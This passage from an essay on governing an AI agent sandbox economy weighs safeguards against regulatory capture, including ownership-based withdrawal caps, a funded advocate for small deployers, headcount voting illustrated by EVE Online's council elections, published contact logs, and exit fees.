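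For withdrawals, the model gives a limit of $7.5 million per owner, the balance a deployer needs to campaign alone against a single vote. This limit would remove $22.5 million of the five firms' money and cost a company that charges 1% about $225,000 a year. With four votes, the limit could be $30 million, and none of that money would have to leave. The limit should be in dollars, because 7.5% of V would allow $75 million in a sandbox of $1 billion. The limit fails if a deployer can divide its balance among subsidiaries, so someone has to know who owns each account.

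The need for a central registry conflicts with the wish to avoid a single point of capture. Tomašev and colleagues describe this conflict without settling it, and their design has both central and decentralized parts. The central parts include the registry and the circuit breakers. The decentralized parts are several independent overseers with the power to investigate and intervene, nested sub-markets behind firewalls, and licensed private auditors and insurers who compete to certify safety.

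One way to divide the work for withdrawals would be to keep ownership records in a single directory and require two bodies to agree on any exemption. With several directories, a deployer could register with whichever required the least information. Competing auditors would be well suited to checking the records and the exemptions, provided the large deployers did not choose and pay them. Otherwise the auditors would have the same conflict of interest as the credit rating agencies.

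### A paid advocate for small deployers and outsiders

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that repeated dealings and regulatory discretion let a regulator and a firm cooperate, but also let the firm capture the regulator. Rotating staff frequently would prevent capture but lose the cooperation. They proposed "tripartism", which adds a public interest group as a third party. The group sees all the information the regulator sees, has a seat when the regulator and firm negotiate, and can take the firm to court on the same terms as the regulator. A firm would then have to win over the group as well.

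In a sandbox, a levy of 0.15% on all balances would raise $150,000 a year for such an advocate. Each small deployer would pay $15 and each large one $18,000. Because the levy is compulsory, deployers can't free-ride, and the operator doesn't have to wait for 4,000 people to organize.

An effective advocate for the small deployers reverses the operator's decision. In Grossman and Helpman's formula, once the small deployers are organized too, an operator with any concern for general welfare refuses the higher cap. A company that ignores outsiders would be indifferent, but if the advocate also represents outsiders, their $1 million loss leads the company to refuse as well.

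But the formula assumes that an organized group can offer the operator as much as the outcome is worth to the group, and an advocate with $150,000 can't offer $1.2 million. If its arguments lead the operator to count only a quarter of the small deployers' loss, the operator still gives way at any weight below 0.9, compared with 1.2 when nobody speaks for them. Ayres and Braithwaite's third power matters because an advocate that can suspend a change until an independent review has finished does not need to match the large deployers' money.

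Daniel Schwarcz studied consumer representation in American insurance regulation for Carpenter and Moss's book. Texas pays a public counsel to argue for policyholders, and the national association of state insurance regulators funds consumer representatives to attend its meetings. He concluded that such programmes can influence decisions, but that much depends on their design. Stephen Littlechild found that in Florida, settlements between the state's paid consumer advocate and utilities accounted for most of the money that customers saved through rate cuts over several decades. The utilities got accounting flexibility in return, so the advocate succeeded by bargaining as well as by objecting.

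The large deployers may also try to capture the advocate, which is easier if the operator appoints it. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting rival groups compete for the role. They also worried about zealots. An advocate whose budget depends on having disputes could oppose a looser cap even when the reserve fully covers it, which would cost each small deployer $200 a year.

### Votes by headcount, and what happened in EVE Online

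Small deployers are 4,000 of the 4,005 owners in the model sandbox, so a vote by headcount should favour them as heavily as a vote by balance favours the other five. The longest test of something similar comes from EVE Online, a space game with its own currency and markets, run by the Icelandic company CCP (renamed Fenris Creations in 2026). Since 2008, players have elected a Council of Stellar Management, which advises CCP but can't bind it. Ireland's anthropology thesis, *“Democracy” in a Virtual World* (2013), describes the council as a joint venture between developers and users.

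In EVE Online, players in "null sec" alliances fight over territory in the game's lawless regions and belong to large coalitions, which gave them an early advantage in council elections. Engadget's *EVE Online's sixth CSM election results are in* (2011) reported that organized voting had won seats for several of these players, and Ten Ton Hammer explained that alliances already had the messaging and organization to get out the vote. Players in the safer regions knew little about the council and showed little interest in it. Even in 2012, when players cast a record 59,109 votes, only about 17% of those eligible voted, according to CCP's *CSM 7*.

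Large alliances came to hold most of the elected seats. In 2021, members of the null sec blocs won seven of ten, split four to three between two rival coalitions, according to The Nosy Gamer's *Council Of Stellar Management 16 Election Results* (2021), a post on a blog that analyses the voting files. The blog's follow-up post, *Fun Facts About CSM 16 Election Results* (2021), shows that this required few votes, as only about 38% of ballots matched the first three names on a bloc's recommended list. The blocs' real share was higher, because some members surely voted their own way.

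No single coalition has had a majority in the elections the blog covers. The Imperium, the best organized, came closest in 2018, when it won five of ten seats although its official list accounted for only 22.6% of ballots. According to The Nosy Gamer (2018), the Imperium should have won three at most. It won one of the other two because a rival's candidate was disqualified during the voting, and the other because its candidate was popular in his own right.

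CCP has used a ranked ballot since 2013 to avoid wasted votes. Votes that a candidate doesn't need pass to the voter's next choice, which has helped both disciplined coalitions and smaller groups. Coalitions use the system to pass their surplus down a list, but The Nosy Gamer's *Six Takaways From The CSM 14 Election* (2019) points out that higher turnout raises the number of votes needed for a seat and leaves less surplus. That year 1,000 more ballots followed the Imperium's list than in 2018, yet the candidate in its third spot received only 70 more surplus votes from another candidate on the list. Ranking also let smaller groups pool their votes. Players in the game's "wormhole" regions won a seat with votes passed on from two losing candidates, one of whom had campaigned against the blocs.

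The designer of EVE Online's original player council told Game Developer, "We do not select those representatives." Since 2023, however, CCP has chosen two members, in addition to the elected ones, from the candidates who finished eleventh to twentieth. CCP says in *CSM 19 Shaping the Future of New Eden* that it picks them for their expertise. In *Introducing Your CSM21 Representatives*, wilhelm2451 (2026) notes that CCP can use these seats to add a missing point of view, or to find people who will repeat what it has already decided.

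The EVE record suggests that per-head voting favors whoever can get people to vote. A large deployer is a single owner, unlike an alliance with thousands of members, but it may have many accounts. If each of the five large deployers runs 300 agents, each with its own account and vote, together they have 1,500 votes. The small deployers would cast 680 at EVE's 17% turnout. Tying each account to a verified owner, with one vote per owner, would reduce the large deployers' total to five.

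An operator could then require a majority by headcount as well as by balance, which neither side can reach alone. The large deployers would have to persuade small ones or buy their votes. At 17% turnout, if all 680 small deployers who vote oppose them, they would need 676 more votes from small deployers who would not otherwise have voted. Because one vote almost never decides the result, a small deployer might sell theirs for $5. At that price, 676 votes would cost $3,380. In EVE's 2018 election, there were unproven rumours that a candidate had bought about 550 votes, which the rules would have allowed.

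Identity checks don't stop someone from giving shares to real people to gain votes. In 2009, the buyout of the Hong Kong telecoms company PCCW needed approval from a majority of shareholders by number, as well as three-quarters by value. Shortly before the vote, hundreds of insurance agents each received 1,000 shares. The agents were real people who held the shares in their own names. The buyout passed the vote, but the Court of Appeal blocked it. An operator could ban payment for votes and count only owners who had held a minimum balance for a year. It would also need to reach small deployers directly, as the boards of British investment trusts did when their small shareholders voted down proposals from the hedge fund Saba.

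### Publishing contacts before the decision

If the operator publishes its log of contacts with deployers and their agents before a vote, an advocate or a journalist can see what the large deployers want while there is still time to object. If the operator publishes the log a month after the vote, it is useful only for auditing.

CCP publishes minutes of its summits with the players' council. *The CSM 13 Winter Summit 2019 Minutes* describes this as a way to provide as much transparency as possible, and credits the council with influencing a number of changes to the game. The minutes leave out the regular meetings between summits, and council members work under confidentiality agreements, so players can see that the council had influence but cannot tell whether members from the large alliances used it in their own favor.

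Publication also changes what people say. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings with a five-year delay. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) found that, after the change, newer members brought more topics and data to the discussion of the economy but engaged less freely in the discussion of policy. A sandbox's risk staff might likewise prepare better and disagree less. The operator could publish the staff's contacts with deployers and their final advice, and keep their internal arguments private for a few years.

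### An exit fee for those who bear the risk

An operator can charge for the harm that large withdrawals do instead of refusing them. Tomašev and colleagues recommend such charges for other harms, such as when an agent fills a shared database with near-duplicates, making searches slower and less accurate for everyone. The fee would rise with the share of the new material that repeats what is already there. They also propose that agents post a bond before risky tasks. A forfeited bond would go to an insurance pool or to whoever suffered the harm.

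The model sandbox could let any deployer withdraw up to 10% a month, charge a fee on everything above 2%, and pay the proceeds to small deployers and an outside fund. To make up for the looser cap, the fee would have to raise $1.2 million a year for small deployers and $1 million for outsiders. If the five large deployers together withdrew an extra $20 million a year, the rate would be 11%. They would gain only $1.2 million from the looser cap, so they would prefer the old one. They would accept the full fee only if small deployers' run losses were below 2.5% of balances, which is also the point at which the change starts to do more good than harm. Whether the large deployers accept the fee therefore tests their claim that faster withdrawals are worth it.

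Funds already use a version of this. American mutual funds may charge up to 2% on quick redemptions, and the money stays in the fund for the remaining investors. Many British bond funds lower the price they pay when a lot of investors leave at once. Dunhong Jin and three co-authors (2022) found that investors in those funds withdrew significantly less in times of stress, because they no longer gained by leaving first. In calm periods, however, the funds attracted less money.

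Large deployers would lobby over the fee rate, and the operator would have to estimate the harm with the same uncertain figures as before. Small deployers who receive the fee income may also stop objecting to a looser cap. That is reasonable if the fee covers their losses, but people outside the sandbox would lose the small deployers' support, and paying those outsiders is difficult because nobody knows who they will be. If the operator keeps the proceeds, it has a reason to encourage the withdrawals it charges for.

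### The case against rigid rules

All of these safeguards also make it harder to loosen rules that should be loosened. A firm that puts $12 million into the model sandbox needs 50 months to get it all out. If it values quick access at 2% of its balance a year, as the model assumes, it will turn down any project in the sandbox that doesn't earn an extra $240,000 a year to make up for the wait, and nobody would see the projects lost this way.

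Between 1991 and 1998, Chile discouraged short-term foreign investment by requiring part of each inflow, at first 20% and later 30%, to sit at the central bank without interest, usually for a year. The rule applied to money coming in, but it cost investors most when they planned to withdraw soon. Kristin Forbes (2007) found that smaller listed companies had more trouble financing investment while the rule lasted, but larger ones did not, and that the difference disappeared afterwards. A sandbox that adopted a rigid cap to protect small deployers could similarly make it harder for them to find outside investors.

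Tight rules also push value into channels that the operator can't see. EVE players may buy an item called PLEX from CCP with real money and sell it to other players for the game's currency, but CCP forbids them to turn that currency back into real money. Some players do so anyway on a black market, and CCP bans the accounts it catches. In a capped sandbox, deployers could settle a debt outside in return for a transfer inside, and the operator's records would show an ordinary trade. The reserve formula would then use the wrong figures, and the deployers with the best outside connections would escape the cap.

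An override would let the operator respond, but it would also give lobbyists something to ask for. A fixed review every two years is probably the better compromise, and the advocate could use it to argue for or against loosening the cap. If accounts sell at a deep discount, or outside settlements become common, the reviewers have evidence that the cap is too tight.

### Who gains from keeping the sandbox closed

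Capture can also keep a cap in place after its purpose has gone. Lenders inside the sandbox benefit when borrowers can't leave, and established deployers may like a cap that deters new competitors. Venezuela's exchange controls, introduced in 2003, gave some firms good reason to defend them. Firms with permission to buy dollars at the official rate could resell them for much more on the black market, and in 2013 the head of the central bank said that shell companies had taken a large part of the dollars sold at the official rate in 2012.

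The operator may profit too. If the sandbox company backs all $100 million of balances with government bonds paying 4% and keeps the interest, it earns $4 million a year, four times what it collects from a 1% fee. Circle, which issues a digital dollar, earned nearly all of its 2024 revenue from its reserves, though its large customers can redeem on demand. If a looser cap led deployers to keep a fifth less money inside, the sandbox company would lose $1 million a year in interest and fees. It could refuse to loosen the cap for that reason and describe the refusal as concern for small deployers.

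A company that keeps the payout cap for its own income has a clear conflict of interest, but under Carpenter and Moss's tests, this would count as capture only if deployers had pressed for it. Separating the rule-setter from the interest income matters as much here as separating it from the fees. Paying the interest to account holders would remove most of the incentive to keep the cap. An operator with reserves equal to V needs no cap, because it could pay out every balance on the first day, but it would also lose the most interest by removing one.
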